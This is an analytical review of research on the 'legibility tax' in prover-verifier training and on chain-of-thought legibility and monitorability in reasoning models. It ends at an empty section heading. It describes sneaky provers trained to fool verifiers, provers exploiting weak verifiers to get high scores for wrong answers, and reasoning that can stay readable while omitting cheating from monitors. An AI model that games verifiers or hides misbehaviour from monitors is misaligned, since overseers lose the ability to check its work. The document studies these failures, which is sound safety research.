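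The researchers had a practical reason for this design. Training went worse when they tried a reward that put correctness first. This reward, called "correctness-gated convincingness", gave a solution its verifier score if it fitted the prover's role and −2 otherwise. In the example, the four solutions would score 2.0, −2, 0.8 and −2, so every right solution would score higher than every wrong one. But between rounds 1 and 3 the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, not more. Helpful and sneaky solutions also remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the researchers suspect that the verifier was learning to recognise style. They also say they may not have tuned this reward well. They did not show its solutions to human judges, so it is unclear whether putting correctness first would have reduced the tax while keeping the solutions legible.

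With a third reward, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without roles only to raise the verifier's score, regardless of correctness. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which happened repeatedly against the weaker verifiers because the prover found wrong solutions that those verifiers scored highly. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but human judges in a small pilot study were not significantly better at checking solutions from later rounds.

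### The verifier's size mattered

The results also depended on the verifier's size, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, but badly with smaller or larger ones.

With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one sample, for the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define useful concepts and notations, started counting dollars, and answered 385 instead of 45. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small model may be unable to check solutions. A prover rewarded for convincing it would then learn to produce whatever the verifier happened to score highly.

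When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover performed strongly, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The evidence about legibility here is limited because it comes from samples and from the same potentially flawed pilot study.

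The prover performed strongly when the verifier was changed to one of equal size, even though the kind of reward, the shared weights and the use of a single text for working and proof all stayed the same. These other possible explanations therefore don't seem enough to cause a large loss of accuracy by themselves. A verifier as capable as the prover can probably recognise many right answers however badly they are written, perhaps by solving the problems itself. Its score then works much like an automatic check of the final answer, so the training resembles correctness-only training and has the same effect on legibility.

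A weaker verifier misses more right solutions, and the persuasion-first reward penalises the prover for them. The most plausible account, then, is that much of the tax came from right solutions that the verifier failed to recognise. Two other observations fit this:

- When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only persuasion, larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy in the prover.
- In the main run, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round although its weights were reset each time. The verifier's training data was the only thing that the researchers deliberately changed between rounds.

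Longer training is another possible explanation for the second observation. The sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed in later rounds, so those rounds lasted longer and the helpful prover also received more training.

If this account is right, a somewhat stronger verifier could reduce the tax, as long as it was still weak enough to need a readable solution. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute would be a natural choice, since it was also harder to fool. But the human judgements in the main study come from the run with a verifier ten times smaller, and nobody has measured how the tax and human legibility change together as verifier size varies.

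### Limited tuning and one easy dataset

The researchers did little to minimise the legibility tax. They mainly tuned the proportion of solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data, and they chose it to make the verifier harder to fool, not to make the prover more accurate. They tuned it for only one verifier size with the main reward and reused it for the others, so they cannot rule out that the smallest and largest verifiers failed because of poor settings. They used the defaults from ChatGPT's training for the learning rate and the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The 20-point loss is therefore the result of a first attempt, and better settings might reduce it.

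The experiment also used a single dataset, GSM8K with synthetic additions, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as relatively easy, with fairly standard solutions. The starting model had already been trained on some GSM8K problems. The researchers saw similar patterns when they repeated the procedure with a model that had no special training in mathematics, but they did not test harder mathematics or programming. The tax could well be larger there, because solving a hard problem often involves more false starts than a clean proof can show, and a small verifier would probably reject more of the right answers.

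## How the tax can be measured

To measure the legibility tax, researchers need to train two copies of the same starting model, one for correctness alone and one for checkability, on the same problems and with the same training budget. They then compare the two copies' accuracy on new problems:

legibility tax = accuracy after correctness-only training − accuracy after checkability training.

For OpenAI's experiment this is roughly 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points. Kim and Lee ran their own version with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and found a gap of 34.7 points on 1,024 test problems. Whether that is a bigger tax depends on how one expresses it:

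| | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of the starting model | about 40% | 9.6% |
| After correctness-only training | about 80% | 57.0% |
| After checkability training | about 60% | 22.3% |
| Tax in percentage points | 20 | 34.7 |
| Share of the possible improvement lost | 50% | 73% |
| Wrong answers compared with correctness-only training | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |

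Kim and Lee's tax is larger in points and as a share of the improvement, but slightly smaller as a multiple of wrong answers. The share of the improvement is probably the most useful figure for comparing training methods, because it accounts for how much the model could learn. The number of wrong answers matters more to people who rely on the model.

Kim and Lee also changed parts of OpenAI's method. They used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a different loss for the verifier, and they gave the sneaky prover the right answer so that it did not have to work out which answer to avoid. They stopped in round 4, after the sneaky prover had failed to catch up with the helpful one in eight passes through the training problems. Some of the 34.7-point gap may therefore come from their version of the training rather than from checkability itself. Chance in the choice of test problems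 could move the gap by only about four points either way, but the gap might also vary between training runs, and measuring that would require repeated runs.

### Why one number is not enough

The tax compares the two models' accuracy but not their legibility. During training, a model moves along a curve of accuracy and legibility combinations. OpenAI's correctness-only model rose from about 40% accuracy to about 80%, so it must have passed through 60%, the accuracy of the checkability-trained model. If its solutions at that point were as easy to check as the checkability-trained model's, OpenAI could have had the same result by stopping training early, without a verifier or a sneaky prover.

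The tax would be 20 points in either case, so it can't tell a developer whether checkability training is worth doing. For that, one has to compare the two methods at the same level of legibility. Let C be the highest accuracy that correctness-only training reaches at any point, and let C(ℓ) and K(ℓ) be the highest accuracies that correctness-only and checkability training reach while keeping legibility at or above some level ℓ. Then

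- C − K(ℓ) is the price of legibility ℓ under checkability training;
- K(ℓ) − C(ℓ) is what checkability training gains over stopping early.

Suppose the correctness-only model was 50% accurate when it was last as legible as the checkability-trained model. The checkability-trained model would then be 20 points less accurate than the most accurate model, but 10 points more accurate than if correctness-only training had stopped at that earlier point.

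Kirchner and colleagues do not provide enough data to calculate that gain. Their contractors judged the correctness-only run at just three points, and the researchers concede that they had no principled rule for stopping it earlier. Accuracy on the training problems keeps rising while legibility falls, so the reward does not indicate when to stop. Somebody has to measure legibility during the run and decide how much of it to give up.

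Researchers could set a minimum level of legibility in advance and pick the most accurate checkpoint that meets it. They would then have to test that checkpoint on fresh problems, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck.

Instead of using checkability training, a developer could stop training early, strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or lower the limit on length. Each of these settings has its own curve of accuracy against legibility. Checkability training has one too, and a verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy and poor legibility. Checkability training is worth using only if it beats the best of the simpler alternatives.

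### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Both models should have the same training problems, learning algorithm, penalty, length limit and prompt. Kim and Lee told their correctness-only model to reason step by step, but told the helpful prover to explain every step in detail and make the solution easy to check. Such instructions can change accuracy and style even before training. A good control would be a correctness-only model with the helpful prover's prompt.

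The rule for ending training should also be the same for both models. Kirchner and colleagues trained the correctness-only model for a fixed number of steps, but in the main run they ended each round of checkability training when the sneaky prover succeeded. They say that rounds with and without this rule looked similar. Even so, comparing the best checkpoint of one run with the last checkpoint of another would distort the measured tax.

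"The same training budget" is harder to define, because checkability training also uses compute on the verifier, the sneaky role and earlier rounds whose weights the researchers discard. Giving both models the same number of steps in which the reward favours right answers isolates the effect of rewarding checkability. A developer who wants to know which method gets more from the same compute should instead compare models trained with equal total compute. In Leike's terms the additional training is a development tax, and it seems clearest to report it separately from the lost accuracy.

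Finally, the same judges should see both models' solutions to the same problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Otherwise a difference in the problems, or in how often the models are right, could look like a difference in legibility.

### Four ways to score legibility

The curve also depends on how legibility is scored, and scoring methods can disagree. One useful test case is Kim and Lee's library problem, in which the correct total is 168 books. Kim and Lee trained a second model to rewrite solutions to make them easier to check. After eight rounds, its solution gave two short steps, 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, and then the answer, 168. The text is clear, but it omits the addition of 42 and 126, the step the original model had missed.

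The sneaky version from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. The working supports the wrong answer as well as the right one, so readers can tell the two solutions apart only by doing the last step themselves.

**Timed human judgement** comes closest to measuring what people want from legibility. But most adults can add 42 and 126 in their heads, so they would probably judge both solutions correctly, and the missing step would not affect the score. In a harder problem, a similar omission might lead them to judge wrongly. Human judgement is also expensive. Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements to compare a handful of checkpoints, and a full curve would need many more.

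Measuring how often a small verifier accepts the prover's solutions takes little enough compute to do at every checkpoint. The measurement has to include wrong solutions as well as right ones. It should also use a different verifier from the one that supplied the training reward, because the prover may have learned to exploit patterns in that verifier's judgments.

To test their verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each problem, built sets with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and checked how often the highest-scoring solution was right. This happened more often in later rounds. Because the sets were balanced, the prover being right more often can't explain the improvement. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round, so either better verifiers or clearer solutions could explain it. Scoring the solutions from every round with one fixed verifier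 would separate these two explanations.

A fixed pass mark can also be misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on solutions by a stronger and a weaker version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so. The stronger model's scores were higher across the board, which can lift more of its wrong answers over a fixed pass mark without making them harder to tell from right ones.

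**An AI judge's readability score** is easy to obtain but measures something narrower. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether it contains all the steps the person would need to reach the answer. They tested the judge by damaging good reasoning. Turning it into code or nonsense cut the legibility score to half or less. Deleting an important step lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high, so a readability score would probably miss the gap in the library solution.

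The scores also cluster near the maximum. Five reasoning models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility on difficult benchmarks. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* used the same method with another judge and found that correctness-only training lowered legibility by 2.1 points out of 100. One level on the scale is worth 25 points, so this is equivalent to about one text in twelve dropping one level. The training may have done little harm to those models' legibility, or the scale may be too coarse to detect the harm.

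**A weaker model's ability to use the text** is a more practical test. In one version, which Roytburg and colleagues call "transfer utility", the weaker model reads part of a stronger model's reasoning and tries to answer the problem. But it may just copy the answer, as it could with the library solution. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long openings of a stronger model's reasoning. In some trials on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models had to answer immediately. In 94.5% of the cases where a weaker model eventually succeeded in these trials, the right answer was already in the text when it first did so.

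When Cheng and colleagues let the weaker models continue the reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared, so the text can help without stating the answer. A weaker model may also succeed because it already knows the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that draws heavily on knowledge, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared even when the models had to answer immediately. A good test would therefore cut the text off before the answer and compare how well the weaker model does with and without that text.

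Transfer utility and the method used by Emmons and colleagues both score only reasoning that led to right answers. They are therefore poor proxies for checkability, which also requires the verifier to reject wrong solutions. Human judges and small verifiers can be tested on both right and wrong solutions, so they seem the better choice for measuring the legibility tax. A coverage score would be a useful addition because it can reveal missing steps that a capable judge fills in without noticing.

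### Converting lost accuracy into computing

A loss of 20 percentage points is hard to compare with a cost in money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the more aligned model needs, at the time of use, to make up for its lower performance. If it needs T% more computing to match the less aligned model's performance, the tax is T%. The model can use the extra computing for "best-of-n", sampling n solutions and keeping the best. If it always needs best-of-2 to catch up, its computing doubles and the tax is 100%.

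For OpenAI's experiment, the question is what it would cost to raise 60% to 80%. Suppose that the checkability-trained model has a 60% chance of solving any problem, that its attempts are independent, and that a perfect selector always picks a right answer if there is one. Two attempts both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so best-of-2 gives 84%. That is more than necessary. If the model makes a second attempt on only a fraction f of the problems, its accuracy is

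0.60 + 0.24f,

which equals 0.80 when f is 5/6. Five extra attempts for every six problems is a tax of about 83%.

This method wastes many second attempts on problems the model has already solved. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking, which selects the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate separately. With a perfect verifier, a developer could check the first attempt and retry only if it was wrong. Each retry would then succeed 60% of the time, so gaining 20 points would take 0.20/0.60, or one retry for every three problems, which lowers the tax to about 33%. That is still well above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

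In his second example, Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40% for using best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. This is correct only if the four attempts come on top of a first one, such as an attempt used to identify the task as difficult. If the first attempt is one of the four, only three are extra and the tax is 30%. His best-of-2 example counts the first attempt as one of the two, and the calculations above also include it.

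Counting attempts is also only a rough measure of computing, because longer solutions use more of it. OpenAI's correctness-only model solved each problem in several ways, so its solutions may have been longer. If they were twice as long as the checkable ones, 1.33 checkable attempts would use a third less computing than one correctness-only attempt, and the tax would be negative. A buyer would care about this total, whereas Leike's formula counts only how much more computing the aligned model needs than before. Another OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes a related "monitorability tax", in which developers also use extra computing when the model runs.

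### Why real retries cost more

The calculation assumed that every problem is equally hard. But a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, and retries add little on either kind. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) gives the value of another attempt after k earlier ones as p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a second attempt this is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1.

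In a typical round of OpenAI's training, about a third of the problems had 128 right attempts or 128 wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues do not say how many were of each kind, and the cost depends heavily on this. The table assumes an overall accuracy of 60%, a perfect verifier, and equal difficulty among all the remaining problems:

| Always right | Always wrong | Chance of solving each of the rest | Extra attempts needed for 80% |
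|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | none | 60% | 33% |
| 1/3 | none | 40% | 50% |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 65% | 63% |
| none | 1/3 | 90% | impossible |

In the last case, the model would reach only 67% even with unlimited retries. More generally, it can't reach 80% if more than a fifth of the problems are too hard for it. The problems it can solve would also vary in difficulty, which would further increase the number of retries needed.

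In a real example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that all problems are again equally hard. It rejects 38% of first attempts, but 16% of those were right. A retry therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 16% to 60%, a gain of 44 points instead of 60, and the tax rises from 33% to 45%.

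A worse verifier can make 80% unreachable. If it accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, then with unlimited retries the model's accuracy approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

A verifier can raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% only if it accepts right answers at least 2.7 times as often as wrong ones. On MATH-500, a smaller set of competition problems, Iyengar found that language models acting as judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% cannot exceed about 73%. Consulting more judges would hardly help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

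A verifier's errors matter more on difficult tasks. On the hardest problem sets Bae tested, the benefit of choosing carefully which problems to retry almost disappeared when the verifier accepted just 5% of wrong answers. With such a verifier, about half of the accepted answers would be wrong if the model is right 5% of the time, compared with about 3% if the model is right 60% of the time.

Checking also takes compute. Iyengar counts one call to a language-model judge as equal to generating one solution. By that count, checking every first attempt would add 100% on top of the 33% for retries, though a verifier as small as OpenAI's would add far less.

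The correctness-only model could use retries too. With a perfect verifier, retrying its wrong answers once would raise its accuracy from 80% to 96% for only 20% more computing, so the checkable model would still be behind. With a real verifier, however, the result depends on how easy each model's solutions are to check. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from the checkable model, but 70% and 50% from the correctness-only model. Then 87% of the checkable model's accepted answers are right, compared with 85% for the correctness-only model, even though the correctness-only model is more accurate overall. These rates are invented. To find the real ones, researchers would have to report separately how often the same verifier accepts right and wrong answers from each model.

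## Whether newer and larger reasoning models are harder to follow

OpenAI's 2024 experiment involved one model and grade-school math. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. If training for right answers generally makes writing harder to follow, the effect should appear in these models. It might also be stronger in larger models, because they do more computation for each token and may need to write down less of their reasoning.

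The studies of reasoning models provide only indirect evidence about the legibility tax. They examine the chain of thought, which can be messy even when the final solution is clear, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' judges read solutions written for a reader. None of the studies has the matched pair of training runs needed to measure the tax. Most compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, though a few follow a model through its training or compare reinforcement learning with another method.

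### Gibberish from DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models and reported that they often wrote illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer. Jose gave one of them, the open model DeepSeek-R1, 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o graded the reasoning for illegibility, and the average score was 4.30, with higher scores meaning less legible text. One passage included the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

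R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and a badly configured server can make it produce seemingly random words. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected that this had happened in Jose's test. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code and questions but used Novita as the host instead of Targon.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
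|---|---:|---:|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | none |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain in the re-run scored above 5, and GPT-4o marked down the three that scored 5 mostly for repetition and difficult chemical notation. R1 was also more accurate without the gibberish, which suggests that it didn't need it. On the questions where the Targon chains had been least legible, 78% of the answers from Targon were wrong, compared with 48% from Novita. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. DeepSeek's own service no longer offers R1, so nobody can use it to settle the matter.

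Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had also given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He thought the results for Alibaba's Qwen models depended less on the host, but was not confident. The R1 result is therefore poor evidence that training for correctness makes reasoning illegible, and the averages for the other open models need the same check.

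### Whether the models used the illegible text

Jose also tested whether illegible passages were useful to the models that wrote them. When the models had to answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, take this to mean that a model can use text that people find nonsensical. They may be right, but removing passages also leaves gaps in the chain of thought, and a model might do worse simply because the remaining text is no longer coherent. Removing legible passages of the same length would have been a useful control.

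A reader can't answer the question by reading the passages. Du and colleagues found that the text of a chain of thought indicates fairly well which steps mattered when the answer is wrong, but barely does so when the answer is right.

In another test, Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little relation between legibility and correctness overall, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. Jose and nostalgebraist then discussed what it would mean for illegible reasoning to "help". It might be better than no reasoning but worse than the legible reasoning the same model could have written. The legibility tax depends on the comparison with legible reasoning. If a model can do equally well in plain language, a developer can train it to use plain language without losing accuracy, however much the model relied on illegible reasoning before.

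Hosting faults probably don't explain some of the strange reasoning. DeepSeek reported poor readability in R1-Zero, a model related to R1. nostalgebraist writes that R1's reasoning is usually fluent, while that of OpenAI's o3 starts out odd but legible and soon becomes much stranger. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter quotes o3's phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and doubts that o3 learned to write this way because it was efficient, since an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word. If o3's language merely drifted, the model might lose little accuracy by using plain wording.

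### What weaker models can do with the reasoning

A judge's impression of a text is only one measure of legibility. Roytburg and colleagues instead measured transfer utility, or how much a strong model's reasoning helps a weak one, as follows:

1. Twelve open reasoning models each attempted 7,033 problems: 5,000 from competition mathematics, 448 from graduate-level science and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test. This produced 84,396 chains of thought.
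2. For the transfer test, the researchers kept only problems that all the large models had solved.
3. They split each chain into sentences and showed a weak model openings of increasing length, from the first 2% to the whole chain.
4. The weak model continued the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and then had to answer.
5. The researchers averaged the weak model's accuracy over all the openings, and then over two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

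Suppose there are only four openings. If the weak model is right 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the time as it sees more of the reasoning, transfer utility is 50%. If its accuracy stays at 10% until it sees the whole chain, transfer utility is 32.5%. Both chains end in the right answer, but only the first gives the weak model steps it can build on.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the twelve, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer. Across the study, Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Longer chains tended to transfer better, but controlling for length left the correlation at −0.37. To rule out copying, the researchers also used only openings that ended before the right answer first appeared. The models' transfer rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the original rankings. They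 do not report the correlation between accuracy and transfer after this check.

The link with accuracy looks weaker at the level of whole models. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36, which is far too narrow for a comparison of twelve models on three sets of problems. They probably treated the individual chains as independent, although chains from one model resemble each other. The twelve models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The correlation becomes about +0.27 without GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the negative relation in the overall ranks depends on a single family of models.

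Even a strong correlation across the twelve models would not show what training did to any of them, because they came from different developers with different data and aims. Roytburg and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's condensed reasoning to training for efficiency. A developer who wanted short reasoning could have produced a model that was both accurate and hard for small models to follow, even if training for correctness had no effect on legibility.

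GPT-OSS-120B also does very well by a different measure. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, grade GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' scales for legibility and coverage. On GPQA Diamond the combined score was 3.79 out of 4. The reasoning is apparently clear and nearly complete to a capable reader, but a model with one billion parameters may be unable to fill in the steps between lines.

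Anwar and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. After 200 steps, its score on GPQA Diamond had fallen to 3.48. This is better evidence about training than a comparison between developers because it follows one model. However, it shows the combined effect of rewarding brevity and correctness.

Transfer utility seems somewhat related to checkability in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether complete reasoning chains, some of them wrong, were correct. They scored the weak models with F1, which is high only if a model catches most wrong chains and is usually right when it flags one. In one test, a larger model had planted an error in the middle of a chain and carried it through to the answer. In another, the reasoning models had made the errors themselves, on problems that most of them failed.

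| Author of the reasoning | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The natural errors of GPT-OSS-120B were much harder to catch than planted ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that strong models make subtler mistakes. Even GPT-OSS-20B, which is less accurate, scored 0.63 on natural errors. But the models failed on different problems, so differences between those problems may explain some of the gap. On the science questions, transfer utility did not predict the monitors' success once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

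### Whether size makes it worse

The twelve models include three pairs from the same family, which make for a somewhat fairer comparison:

| Pair, larger model first | Accuracy | Transfer rank out of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | 81% and 76% | 11 and 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B | 53% and 49% | 8 and 7 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 57% and 64% | 5 and 6 |

The larger model ranks worse in two of the three pairs. In the third, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ranks worse but is more accurate, so the more accurate model ranks worse in all three. That would happen by chance one time in eight, and the differences are only one or two places. Size alone doesn't determine rank, since the three models with 32 billion parameters came second, fourth and tenth.

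OpenAI ran a more controlled test for its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. Monitorability overlaps with legibility, since a monitor can't use text it can't follow. But a legible model may still have low monitorability, because a chain of thought can be easy to read and leave out the cheating.

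The researchers scored monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. They trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. This let them compare large and small models of equal ability.

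OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can often match a large model that reasons briefly, and that the small model is then easier to monitor. This fits the worry that larger models are harder to follow, because a large model can do more of the work without writing it down. The evidence is not strong, though, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

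OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model the "monitorability tax". The announcement describes it as extra computing in one place and as a small loss of ability in another. Both can be true, since the smaller model has to write much more and may still do slightly worse.

The monitorability tax resembles the legibility tax, but developers accept it for a better chance of noticing misbehaviour, rather than of telling right solutions from wrong ones. A model that cheats openly and gets everything wrong in a confusing way would be easy to monitor but hard to check. The monitorability tax also comes from deploying a different model or letting it reason for longer, rather than from training it to write more clearly.

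### What happens during reinforcement learning

OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level, and OpenAI concluded that training at that scale does not materially reduce it. This is the most important evidence against a general decline, because it comes from the kind of training that produces leading models. But OpenAI studied only two runs and warned that much larger ones might have a different effect.

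The result is compatible with the 2024 experiment because the tasks differed. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge a whole solution, while OpenAI's monitors are models that can read a long chain of thought and only need to find evidence of a particular behaviour. A monitor could find the sentence showing that the model used a hint, even in a text that a person would find exhausting to check.

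Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the outcome depends on what the training problems are. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on different kinds of problems for 800 steps. For most of the tests, they inserted a hint into a question and selected cases where it changed the answer. A monitor then had to detect the hint's influence from the chain of thought. The score was the same product that OpenAI used, and these are the average gains for the two models:

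| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability mostly improved early and then levelled off, much as in OpenAI's runs. The early figures are probably somewhat too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. Monitorability did not reliably improve when problem-solving did, and for some combinations of model and subject the two moved in opposite directions.

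Training on harder problems made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much less monitorable. Its average monitorability was 0.21 after training on mathematics problems it seldom solved, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model found too few right answers to settle into consistent habits. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model solved slightly more problems. That looks like a trade-off between accuracy and monitorability, but it comes from one small model.

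These scores may also not show whether a model's reasoning determined its answer. The hints were in the question, so a model could score well by mentioning everything in the question. As monitorability rose, the models' attention shifted towards the question, and attention from the answer to the reasoning often fell. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked the scores against a test in which they altered the reasoning. The two measures agreed well for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model.

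### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Sullivan and Koller come closest to the comparison needed to measure the legibility tax. They trained three small models on the same GSM8K problems in two ways. One method taught the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with the problems, and the other used reinforcement learning from the final answers alone. They repeated each kind of training five times.

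To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller showed three other small models the beginning of a solution, without the problem, and had them guess which answer it would reach. The guesses were less accurate for versions of Llama and Gemma trained by reinforcement than for versions trained by imitation. This was also true when the researchers compared checkpoints of similar accuracy, so how well the models solved the problems doesn't fully explain the difference. In one sample, a Llama model trained by reinforcement confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The kind of training made almost no difference for Qwen.

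Sullivan and Koller think Qwen differed because it had little to learn. Before any training, about 61% of its responses already contained the right answer as either the first or the last one given. It often lost credit only because it kept going and invented further problems, so reinforcement learning mainly had to teach it to stop. Llama rose from about 8% to 23% on the same measure, so it had to learn new skills, and its language could change along with them. The hypothesis is plausible, but three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish it. Kim and Lee's Llama-2 model also learned a great deal from reinforcement learning, but the solution they print from it stayed readable.

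The comparison is also limited by its baseline, a model that imitates human solutions and so should be easy to follow. The gap shows that reinforcement learning produced less legible writing than imitation did, but not that it made the writing less legible than it was before.

Sullivan and Koller also had models read solutions by other models that had the same starting point and the same kind of training but different random choices during training. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-trained models were worse at following one another than the imitation-trained models were. The reinforcement training runs seem to have diverged from one another, so a model trained the same way as the one it monitors does not necessarily understand it better.

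### A theorem about drift and reward

Sullivan and Koller also argue mathematically that developers can't limit changes in a model's language without limiting its reward. If this meant that readable writing always costs accuracy, some legibility tax would be unavoidable. They define language drift as the average over problems x of

KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P describes the reasoning and answers that people would write, and π describes those that the model writes. They prove that for any limit on this quantity there is a looser limit that allows a higher expected reward.

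But the definition counts every difference from people, including being right more often. Suppose that people write a sound solution to some problem 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. Suppose also that a model writes exactly the same sound and faulty solutions, in the same words, but produces a faulty one with probability ε. Its drift on this problem is

0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − ε)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / ε).

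This is zero when ε is 10%, about 0.14 when ε is 1%, and about 0.37 when ε is 0.1%. It grows without limit as the model approaches perfection, even though every solution is one a person might have written. The theorem is therefore compatible with a legibility tax of zero.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model keeps the human reasoning and gives the right answer to a problem people usually get wrong, it must be using the words in a new sense. The definition also counts correct reasoning as drift if few people would have thought of it, even when it is clear. They report no experiment that tests this theorem.

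Another of their theorems supports the more modest claim that training on a fixed set of example solutions puts an upper limit on drift, while rewarding only the final answer does not. This is a more precise version of the earlier point that nothing in the reward protects readability. Sullivan and Koller emphasise that the theorem does not imply that drift will occur.

### Models released in 2026

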